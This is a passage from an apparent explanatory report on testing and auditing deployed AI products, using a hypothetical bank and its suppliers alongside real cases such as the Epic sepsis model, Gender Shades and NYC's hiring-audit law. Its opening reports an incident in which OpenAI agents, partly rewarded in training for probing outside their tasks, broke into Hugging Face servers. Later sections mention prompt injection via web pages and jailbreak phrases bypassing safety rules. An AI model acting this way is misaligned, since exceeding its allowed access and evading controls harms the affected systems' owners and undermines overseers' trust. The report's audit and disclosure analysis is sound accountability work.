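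After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant that nobody could restart an agent from just before the attack and change one condition, as Anthropic's staff did when they studied their own incidents. The investigators could read the agents' stated reasons but could not test whether the agents would have behaved differently if, for example, they had been given a solvable task.

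Redaction reduced the evidence readers could judge for themselves. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 and required paraphrases for some of the rest. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

### Whether the investigation was independent

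Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an "excellent precedent" for outside investigations. OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was under way, shared over a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and collected more data when the first set proved inadequate. Wijk and colleagues accepted no payment apart from free credits.

Critics online argued that the report's terms prevented real independence. OpenAI set the dates, had to agree to the questions, supplied the evidence and could remove non-public information from the report. It could also decline to invite the same people after the next incident.

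The investigators' own account partly supports the critics. They write that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. OpenAI commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. But they stand by their substantive conclusions, and they contradicted OpenAI's original explanation of the motive. Readers can reasonably give more weight to the report's specific findings than to its favourable description of OpenAI's cooperation.

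### What the investigation added and what stayed unknown

The outside investigators gave the public a better-supported explanation of the motive and a measure of how complete their evidence was. By pressing for more data, they also made OpenAI assemble a fuller set of transcripts while it was still writing its own report, which drew on their work.

They could not establish why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July, but they suspected that something outside the agents had shut them down. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report also omits the exact prompt. Wijk and colleagues do describe the prompt's central rule, that agents could use only the intended weakness in each program.

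OpenAI is the only source for how the behaviour arose in training. The company searched its training records and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one of the runs that produced the main model. OpenAI had sometimes rewarded them for doing so. METR later agreed to examine another OpenAI training run, which could show whether the problem has continued but would not by itself confirm OpenAI's account of the earlier run.

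The investigation's scope did not include remediation. OpenAI reports that it has isolated its test systems more strictly, paused some training and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It claims that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI had by then improved, with hindsight, how its monitors detect this kind of behaviour, so the result may be weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar incident. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make such attacks over 100 times less likely, but it describes some of these experiments as preliminary.

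Wijk and colleagues did not test any of these measures. Hugging Face could confirm that it had fixed the weaknesses in its own systems, but it had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the agents would not escape again.

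## Testing the deployed product

Hugging Face caught the July break-in by monitoring its own servers, though it knew nothing about OpenAI's tests. Bank D can also find faults without knowing how A, B and C built their parts, by questioning the finished assistant and checking its answers. An outside auditor can do much the same through a customer account, but only D can compare the answers with its own logs and with what later happened to the customer.

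### Building a local test set

A local test set is a collection of questions and correct answers for the setting where the product will be used. D could take 500 questions customers have asked, remove personal details, and have its disputes staff write the correct answer to each. A could not write this test, because it doesn't know D's policies.

D should look at the results by topic. If 20 of the 500 questions concern dispute deadlines and the assistant gets only those 20 wrong, it still scores 96%. D therefore needs many questions on topics where a wrong answer costs customers money. Even if the assistant answers 300 deadline questions correctly, some doubt remains, because an assistant that is wrong 1% of the time would pass that test about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

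If the assistant can act, the test should cover its actions as well as its text. An outside auditor can read a message confirming a refund, but D's account records show whether the refund took place. D should also keep some test questions secret from C, because if C tuned its package on them, a high score might show only that the assistant had learned those answers.

### What logs and complaints add

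A test set contains only the questions somebody thought to include. Logs of real conversations show what customers asked, which documents the assistant retrieved and which tools it used. D's staff could check a random sample of 200 conversations a week. The sample has to be random rather than drawn from conversations a monitor has flagged, because the monitor flags only the kinds of fault it can detect.

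Complaints can reveal a fault that nobody expected, but they are a poor measure of how common it is. A customer who believes a false deadline has no reason to complain. If the assistant misinformed 400 people and 1% of them found out and complained, D would receive four complaints. After the first complaint, D should search its logs for every conversation about deadlines.

### Testing again after an update

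D's results go out of date when A releases a new version, B changes its serving software or C edits a filter. The statistical tests that check which model an endpoint serves can miss a switch between two releases of the same model. Repeating the local test set measures more directly whether the answers have become worse, which is what D cares about.

Suppose the assistant answered 475 of the 500 questions correctly before an update and 457 afterwards. D should compare the two runs question by question. If 30 answers went from right to wrong (*b*) and 12 went from wrong to right (*c*), McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, gives

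*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*) = 18 / √42 ≈ 2.8.

This is above 1.96, so chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. The 30 newly wrong answers are more useful to D than the fall in the score, because they may share a topic or a document. Some answers change between runs even without an update, so D should first run the set several times on the same version to find out how many do.

D cannot rely on its suppliers to announce every change, so it also needs to repeat the test on a schedule. If D tests every Monday, a change on Tuesday could affect customers for six days before the next test.

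### Why component results do not add up to a system result

C might offer D separate test results for each component as a shortcut. Suppose the model misreads 2% of questions, the document search retrieves the wrong passage for 5%, and the filter removes something important from 3%. D might want to know how often at least one of these failures occurs, but D can work out only a range from the three figures.

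If the same difficult questions cause all the failures, the answer is 5%, the rate of the worst component. If the failures never coincide, it is 2% + 5% + 3% = 10%. If they are independent, it is

1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97) ≈ 9.7%.

In 10,000 conversations, there could be between 500 and 1,000 failures. D could narrow this range by giving all the components the same questions and recording which components fail on the same ones.

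The range doesn't show how many customers receive a wrong answer. Some failures do no damage, as when the filter happens to delete the model's mistake. Customers can also receive wrong answers when every component works as its maker intended, as in the cascades that Neumann and Singh describe. No component test includes those cases, so the true rate of wrong answers could be below 5% or above 10%.

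### Comparing the product with and without each component

D can look for such an interaction by testing the assistant in several configurations. The invented figures below show the share of deadline questions that the assistant gets wrong with two versions of A's model, each tested with and without D's outdated leaflet in the database.

| | Old leaflet removed | Old leaflet present |
|---|---|---|
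| Previous model version | 1% | 2% |
| Latest model version | 1% | 12% |

Adding the leaflet to the previous version raises the error rate by one point, and updating the model without the leaflet doesn't raise it at all. Making both changes raises it by 11 points. The interaction is the part that the separate effects don't explain:

12 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 10 percentage points.

If D had tested only the faulty product with one part changed at a time, it would have found that either removing the leaflet or restoring the previous version nearly solved the problem. A could then blame D's leaflet while D blamed A's update. The full table shows that the fault depends on the leaflet and the update together. D can at least remove the leaflet without waiting for anyone else.

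The number of configurations doubles with each component that D can switch on or off, so covering them all takes eight tests for three components and 1,024 for ten. D should start with components that handle the same text, such as the document search and the filter. D needs C's help because C controls the filter. D should run these tests on a copy of the assistant so that no customer receives an unfiltered answer.

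### Explanations that pass through several companies

D could try to avoid some of this work by asking each supplier to explain what its component does. In the first of two case studies, Hopkins and colleagues tested how well this works. Their theorem on relayed explanations covers a single line of models, but their experiment also varied how many suppliers each company had.

Each company in the simulation had a small neural network that received twelve numbers about a case, together with the outputs of its suppliers' models. The researchers used LIME to explain the final prediction directly. LIME changes the inputs slightly and fits a linear formula to the effect on the output. They compared this direct explanation with a relayed one, which combined each company's explanation of its own step with those from its suppliers. They made this comparison for 100 cases in each of 50 runs, usually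 with 50 or 100 altered inputs per explanation.

The squared difference between the relayed and direct explanations grew in longer and wider chains for the median case and the worst tenth of cases. It seemed to shrink in the best tenth, but the differences there were tiny.

A downstream company could avoid this loss of accuracy by querying its suppliers' models itself, but one explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries. D may find it cheaper to test the assistant's answers than to explain them reliably.

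### How upstream choices limit what a downstream company can change

In their second case study, Hopkins and colleagues examined whether a company that fine-tunes a model can avoid the effects of choices made by the developer that trained it. They used Waterbirds, a set of images in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. A classifier should identify the bird without relying on the background, so they treated the background as the sensitive attribute, like sex or race in a hiring decision.

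They trained image classifiers to minimise

prediction error + *α* × unfairness,

where *α* sets how heavily training penalises unfairness, and then fine-tuned those models with a penalty of their own. They varied *α* between 0 and 25.6 and used three definitions of fairness, such as equal rates of positive predictions for both groups. In total they trained more than 10,000 models.

Stronger fairness penalties on the base model worsened the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in the fine-tuned models. The base developer's definition of fairness also affected that trade-off more than the definition used in fine-tuning. These results don't mean that developers should ignore fairness. Hopkins and colleagues expect other design choices to have similar effects.

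They also prove a result for a simpler setting, in which fine-tuning only reweights features that the base model has already learned:

(*ε*ᵥ / *ε*ₚ) × *K*₁ ≤ ‖*r*‖ ≤ *η*ᵥ × *K*₂

Here *ε*ₚ measures how much the base model's predictions depend on an attribute that its developer wanted it to ignore, and *ε*ᵥ measures the same for the fine-tuned model. The downstream company wants its model to ignore a different attribute, and *η*ᵥ measures how far the model falls short of that. The size of the new weights is ‖*r*‖, while *K*₁ and *K*₂ depend on the models. Undoing the base developer's restriction raises *ε*ᵥ and therefore the lower limit, while pursuing the company's own goal reduces *η*ᵥ and therefore the upper limit, so the company has less freedom to choose weights that also make the model accurate.

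The experiment used one set of bird pictures and fairly small models, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a bank's assistant. But it gives D a reason to be cautious when C offers to fix a fault by further fine-tuning. D should rerun its whole test set afterwards, because fixing the fault may make something else worse.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of a local test contradicting a developer's figures comes from American hospitals. Epic Systems' patient-record software included a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment matters. Epic developed the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals used it, but Epic published little about how it worked.

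Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and reported an AUROC of only 0.63 in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021.

At the alert threshold examined, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

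That 12% partly reflects how common sepsis was at Michigan, at about 7% of stays. The share of correct alerts is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the share of patients with sepsis, *s* is the share of those patients whom the model flags (33%), and *f* is the share of other patients whom it flags by mistake (17%). If only 2% of patients had sepsis and the other two rates stayed the same, fewer than 4% of alerts would be correct. A hospital therefore cannot take another hospital's figure as its own, even if the model works equally well in both.

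Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. A different threshold would have changed the number of missed patients and false alarms, but it could not have raised the AUROC, which takes every threshold into account. Part of the gap probably arose because Epic had trained the model on a definition of sepsis that relied on billing codes, whereas the Michigan team used standard clinical criteria.

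The gap took a long time to become public. The Michigan data began in December 2018, and the study appeared two and a half years later, although a smaller Colorado study had reported an AUROC of 0.73 in 2019. In October 2022, nearly four years after the start of the Michigan data, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. Some hospitals had used the model for even longer. Any hospital with enough analysts could have run a similar test without Epic's code, since it already had the scores and the diagnoses.

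According to STAT, Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model less reliant on doctors' orders for antibiotics. A model that relies on those orders may give a warning only after a doctor has suspected an infection. Epic also began to recommend training the model on each hospital's own data before using it. This could improve accuracy, but it also gives each hospital a different model, which strengthens the case for local testing.

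Later research found that the original model's measured accuracy depended heavily on which part of a patient's stay was tested. In 2024 Fahad Kamran, Jenna Wiens and colleagues analysed about 77,000 Michigan patients from 2018 to 2020. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the analysis covered their whole stay, 62% when it covered only the period before they met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when it covered only the period before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The patients were treated before Epic overhauled the model, so the study can't show whether the changes worked.

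The model was useful in at least one setting despite its low accuracy. In a randomised trial with about 600 emergency patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland, staff who received its alerts, with support from pharmacists, gave antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours without the alerts. The trial measured the effect of using the model in a particular way, which AUROC doesn't capture. D could use both kinds of study, checking whether its assistant's answers are correct and whether customers who use it file their disputes in time.

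### How banks should treat a model they cannot inspect

If D were an American bank, official guidance would cover the models it buys. Three federal regulators issued the current version in April 2026, which the Federal Reserve published as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Under this guidance, the same principles apply even when a vendor withholds a model's code, data or methodology. The bank should understand the model's design and development data as far as it can, monitor the model's performance and compare its predictions with actual outcomes.

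Under the guidance, internal auditors judge whether the model's validation is rigorous and whether the bank follows its own policies. Other staff or outside specialists do the validation, which means checking how well the model works and where its limits are. They need enough expertise, independence and influence to challenge the model and get it changed.

Consider a bought credit model that predicts defaults by 3% of 2,000 borrowers, or 60 people. If 90 of them default and the cases are independent, the result is about four standard errors above the prediction:

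(90 − 60) / √(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 3.9.

The validators can find this without seeing any code. The internal auditor would ask whether the validators made the comparison on time, whether 90 defaults exceeded the bank's limit, and whether someone then adjusted the model or restricted its use. An auditor who found only the vendor's brochure in the file could report that nobody had validated the model, without knowing whether it was accurate.

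*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, contains guidance that regulators cannot enforce directly. It states that failure to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. Regulators can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. The guidance replaced a 2011 version and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

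It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover D's assistant. In November the OCC (2026) published a separate framework to help its examiners assess these systems, which it calls "super intelligence" in line with a recent executive order. The framework suggests that controls should depend on the possible consequences of a failure. A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

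The framework lists vendor risk and internal audit among the ways a bank can obtain evidence that its controls work. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new expectations for banks. But it suggests that they adapt how often and how independently they validate a system when a supplier updates it continuously. It also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. D could follow both suggestions by repeating a test set after updates and including plenty of questions about deadlines in it.

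General guidance on suppliers is also changing. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes a proposed replacement for the 2023 guidance that is less prescriptive and would keep banks liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. The 2023 guidance stays in force until the new text is final. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced in November that the public would have more time to comment.

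Lighter supervision makes internal auditors more important. In March, Xiao (2026) reported in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* that risk managers feared the US was replacing supervisors with banks' own auditors, which could compromise the auditors' independence.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City requires audits of some AI products. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

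The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to act on a low one. It also doesn't require ratios for age or disability.

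An audit might not show how the tool works at the employer that publishes the audit. The city's rules let auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer that has never used it can rely entirely on the others' data. A tool could therefore have a good ratio overall but a poor one at a company with unusual applicants or job requirements.

Few employers have published audits. In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (4.6%) and 13 notices to candidates (3.3%). Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every public report up to November 2024 and found 44, which covered 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies used hiring software, according to an industry report.

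These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers hiring software only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, software does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the score the same weight as an interview can decide the law doesn't apply, and doesn't have to publish its reasoning. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance", because someone who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company broke the law or wasn't covered by it.

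The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could investigate, but it mostly waited for complaints. A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had received only two complaints about AI hiring tools in roughly two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, operators failed to direct three-quarters of them to the department.

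The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The 17 cases were unconfirmed, but the difference suggests that the department's checks were unreliable. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department kept incomplete records and has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

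Better enforcement could catch employers that failed to publish a required audit, but it would not require them to correct a biased tool. Illinois has taken a more direct approach, with amendments in force since January 2026 that prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

### What the AI Agent Index found

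A deployer that cannot run every test itself will look for results from the product's developer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined what developers disclose about 30 widely used agents, including information on safety and evaluation. These agents are finished products, such as coding assistants and web-browsing agents, and most run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no public information about third-party testing. Only four had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers may have run tests without publishing them, and some agents may have better documentation now, since the Index covers them as of the end of 2025.

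The system card for the underlying model is a poor substitute for testing the deployed product. A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page, or delete the wrong file once a product gives it access to a computer. If D's assistant can move money, D should ask C for tests of the whole product with its payment tools connected. If C has none, D can run its own tests on dummy accounts before connecting the assistant to real ones.

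## Reporting a fault and getting a response

Testing can show bank D that its assistant gives customers the wrong deadline for disputing a payment, but the cause may lie in a component that another company controls. Somebody then has to identify the component, tell the company responsible and persuade it to act, while customers keep getting the wrong answer.

### The parts of the exposure window

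An auditor who wants to know why a repair took so long can divide the exposure window into parts and measure each one. The table shows this for the bank, using invented dates. The fault begins on 3 March, when A's new model version first runs alongside D's outdated leaflet.

| Part | What has to happen | Duration | What D or its suppliers cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the wrong answers | 98 days, until a customer complains on 9 June | D does not know that A has updated the model |
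| Attribution | Somebody identifies the components responsible | 21 days | D cannot inspect C's filter or switch between versions of A's model |
| Notification | A report reaches people who can act on it | 7 days | D deals only with C, and may not know whom to contact at A |
| Correction | A or C changes its component | 28 days | A cannot reproduce the fault without D's documents |
| Rollout | Every affected product receives the change | 21 days | A does not know which products contain its model |
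| Verification | Somebody checks that the change worked | 7 days | A cannot test D's finished assistant |

The exposure window lasts 175 days if the repair works, and D needs another week to find out whether it did. More than half of the window passes before anyone notices the fault. If D had repeated its test set every Monday, it could have caught the fault after six days and shortened the window by 92 days. Attribution, notification and correction together take 56 days, so even instant cooperation from A and C would have saved less time.

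The parts can overlap or happen in a different order. In July, Hugging Face shut out the agents that had broken into its servers, and learned whose they were a week later. Likewise, D could protect its own customers by deleting its old leaflet in June, long before A changes anything. But other banks that use C's package may also have outdated leaflets, and their customers remain exposed until somebody tells the banks.

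Security researchers measure similar intervals for ordinary software. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a framework with nine dates, from the introduction of a flaw to the installation of a fix. A vendor's response time, for example, is the time between receiving a report and acknowledging it. None of the nine dates marks attribution, presumably because the finder of a software flaw usually knows which program contains it. The paper also found that vendors seldom publish the dates, which makes the intervals hard to measure even in a field with decades of practice.

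### How flaw disclosure works

The usual procedure for software is coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately and waits for an agreed time, often 90 days, before publishing the details, so that the maintainer can repair it first. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of how AI is changing the search for software flaws, that the procedure is based on the assumption that nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. That assumption becomes riskier as AI makes flaws easier to find.

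Many faults in AI products occur without an attacker, so *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" for any condition or behaviour that lets a system violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The wrong deadline could count as a flaw, but C might have no form for reporting it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 64% had any channel for reports, and 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. Companies that build applications on other companies' models, as C does, often had generic policies that did not mention AI security.

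D can at least raise the fault through its contract with C. A consumer group that found the fault would have to work out whom to tell, and might know only D's name.

The report also needs enough detail for someone to trace the fault. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases, which had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, such as through a website, an API or another company's product. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. Someone reporting the bank's fault from outside could not supply most of this information. D could supply more, but only if C had passed on A's version number.

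### Why one flaw may need several reports

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Suppose a researcher discovers a phrase that bypasses the safety rules of models from five developers. To report it to all five, the researcher has to find five reporting channels, fill in five forms and accept five sets of rules about publication. If the researcher gives up after the first, the other four developers may learn of the flaw only when somebody misuses it.

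Ordinary faults can also affect several developers at once. In 2020, researchers tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems had a substantial gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclosed, reports that the providers did not disclose this fault before or after the researchers published it. A business that had built a product on any of these systems would have had to learn of the gap from the research.

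Longpre and colleagues built a reporting tool to reduce this work. It requires only six answers, asks further questions where relevant, and can send one machine-readable report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. They refined it with 49 experts from 32 organisations, some of whom used early versions to report real flaws. They have not yet measured whether it speeds up repairs. They also leave for future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or dependence on another company's API, and these matter most to C and D.

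### The legal risk to outside testers

Someone who finds a flaw may decide that reporting it is too risky. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which summarises a study of seven leading developers, warns that AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms of service or by suspending researchers who report flaws. A researcher who breaks those terms in the US might also worry about a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers. If a flaw makes a model produce child sexual abuse material, even possessing or submitting the evidence may be illegal, and few reporting forms explain what to do.

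These risks can delay both finding a fault and reporting it. A tester who could lose an account may avoid the most revealing tests or keep quiet about the results. Anonymous reporting would help, but only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow it. Some researchers instead post flaws on social media, where attackers can read about them as soon as the developer does.

Stanford HAI recommends a safe harbour, which would legally protect people who test systems in good faith. Companies can reasonably worry that attackers would claim to be researchers. A safe harbour could address this by protecting only testers who avoid harming other users, take no more data than they need and report faults privately first.

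D runs less risk when it tests its own assistant, but an aggressive test also sends hostile questions to B's servers and A's model. D should get C's written permission for such tests and check that it covers the suppliers behind C. Otherwise A or B might suspend the account that serves D's customers.

### How often developers respond publicly

Government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations have published hundreds of reports on leading models. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Harvard's Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues searched for evidence that companies and governments had acted on these reports. The table shows how they narrowed down the findings.

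| Step | What counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Evaluations of leading models by outside organisations, from March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 |
| Findings | Each distinct result in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | Test results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard according to developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Significant-risk findings | Findings that met criteria set in advance | 179 |
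| No adequate public response | Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate response that the company had documented publicly | 154 (86.0%) |

A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. These criteria would exclude a general promise to improve safety, or a new filter that solved the problem if the company did not mention the evaluation.

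Casper and colleagues also documented some uptake in public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. An evaluator who hopes a government will force a repair therefore has very little precedent to rely on.

### Why a missing response may hide a repair

Someone could easily misread the 86% as the share of faults that companies ignored. A company that fixed a fault quietly falls into the same category as one that did nothing. If *q* is the share of the 154 findings that companies quietly fixed, and all 25 documented mitigations worked, the share of significant-risk findings that companies fixed is

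(25 + 154*q*) / 179.

The share fixed would be 14% if companies made no quiet fixes, 57% if they quietly fixed half of the 154, and 91% if they quietly fixed nine in ten. The study cannot show which figure is closest to the truth.

Companies do fix faults without announcing it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) observes that successful audits are harder to find than failures, because companies often correct what a thorough audit finds before the product launches. A company may also avoid crediting an evaluator because the credit would confirm that it had sold a faulty model. Sometimes a newer model solves the problem without anyone trying to fix it. The most recent findings are also hard to judge, since a finding from August 2026 had been public for less than four months when the study appeared.

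Casper and colleagues find limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify, a more cautious conclusion than the headline figure might suggest. The numbers support this conclusion. The lack of a public response is itself a problem, because if A quietly corrected its latest model, C and D would not know that the version they still use has the fault.

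Three kinds of data could help show whether a developer quietly fixed a reported fault or did nothing. The most direct is results from repeating each evaluator's test on the original model and on later versions. The second is results from comparable developers that had received no report, which researchers would need to judge whether the report caused any improvement, because newer models tend to improve anyway. The third is the dates on which companies received a report, acknowledged it and released a fix, which companies could publish. Part of the software industry already does this. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) measures vendors' repair times using records from the Zero Day Initiative, which notes when it reported each flaw and publishes an advisory once the vendor has shipped a fix.

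Some AI evaluations have left a similar record. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, along with OpenAI's follow-up. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer's published response could also list who is responsible for each recommendation and when the work is due. An auditor could then check on that date whether the work was finished.

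Casper and colleagues want formal procedures for response and follow-up, like those in food, medicine, energy, transport and finance. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, cannot order repairs, but the Secretary of Transportation must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. A similar rule for AI would put refusals on record, though it would not guarantee repairs.

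### What happened after the Gender Shades audit

An older study did retest products after an audit. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people's gender from photographs. The audit, known as Gender Shades, found far more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The auditors sent the companies the results on 19 December 2017, without naming the other companies, and the findings became public with all three names 52 days later.

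*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not.

| Company | In the first audit? | Days until a new version | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 66 | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 189 | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 190 | 9.9% | 1.6% |
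| Kairos | No | Not applicable | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not applicable | Not tested | 8.7% |

The audited companies' error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, the group their software had served worst. The drops ranged from 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft reduced the gap between its best-served and worst-served groups from 20.8 points to 1.5, but IBM's gap was still 16.7 points after it released a correction.

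Amazon and Kairos had higher overall error rates in 2018 than any of the three audited companies. For darker-skinned women, the rates were 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos. This fits the idea that companies fix faults when an auditor names them, and that their competitors don't automatically improve as well. The evidence is limited, though, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so both may have been improving too. The comparison also can't separate the effect of being named from the effects of the private warning and the press coverage.

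Raji and Buolamwini had not given the companies the test photographs, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from training on them. They believe naming several competitors at once helped, because a company that did nothing would look worse when the others improved.

*Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon responded to the follow-up study by releasing a new version and citing improvements. The 2020 study used a different set of photographs and measured Amazon's accuracy at 99.75% for gender but only 58.4% for age, which neither earlier audit had covered. Companies may fix what an auditor measures and leave related faults alone. If D complained only about dispute deadlines, C might correct those answers and never check the deadlines for cancelling a loan.

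### How long responses take

The 66 to 190 days in the Gender Shades case come from three companies and a much simpler kind of AI. Recent measurements of response times mostly concern software flaws. One of them covers MCP servers, which connect AI models to outside tools such as calendars and databases. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examines how maintainers responded to 53 security flaws:

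- They treated 33 as a high priority and mitigated them.
- They mitigated eight as a low priority.
- They replied to nine reports without mitigating the flaw.
- They did not respond to three.

Repairs took an average of 37.3 days. The flaws still unpatched when the researchers stopped collecting data had been public for an average of 92.3 days, so their final exposure will be longer. If D's assistant reaches its account tools through an MCP server, D should find out who maintains it and how quickly they fixed earlier flaws.

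An increase in reports does not seem to have slowed repairs so far. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed software vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, while the time from report to fix did not noticeably change in the roughly 1,400 coordinated disclosures they analysed. The average could still hide long delays at small projects with one or two maintainers.

A fault in a model's behaviour may take longer to correct than a fault in its software. A maintainer can often repair software by changing a few lines of code and running the program again. If A had to retrain its model to stop it from quoting the wrong leaflet, A would also need to check that nothing else had become worse. But C could add an instruction to its package in an afternoon, and that might be enough for D.

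Companies also leave unfixed some of the faults they find on their own. *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (2025) follows three product teams that searched their own AI products for features that excluded some users. They found 83 faults and fixed 47 (57%). Outside researchers then tested one team's new version and found that the difference between men's and women's understanding of the product had narrowed significantly. The findings counted by the Belfer Center lack this kind of record, which lists every fault and includes an independent test of the fixes.

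### What the law requires companies to report

Rules in California and the EU require some AI companies to report incidents to the authorities, but neither set of rules would cover most everyday faults. The table applies both to the bank.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Does it cover the wrong deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents | No |
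| EU duty for models with systemic risk | The model's provider | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Almost certainly not |
| EU duty for high-risk systems | The system's provider | Serious incidents | Probably not, since the assistant only explains the bank's policies |

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers death or injury caused by the theft of a model's weights or by loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The final category is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test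 designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

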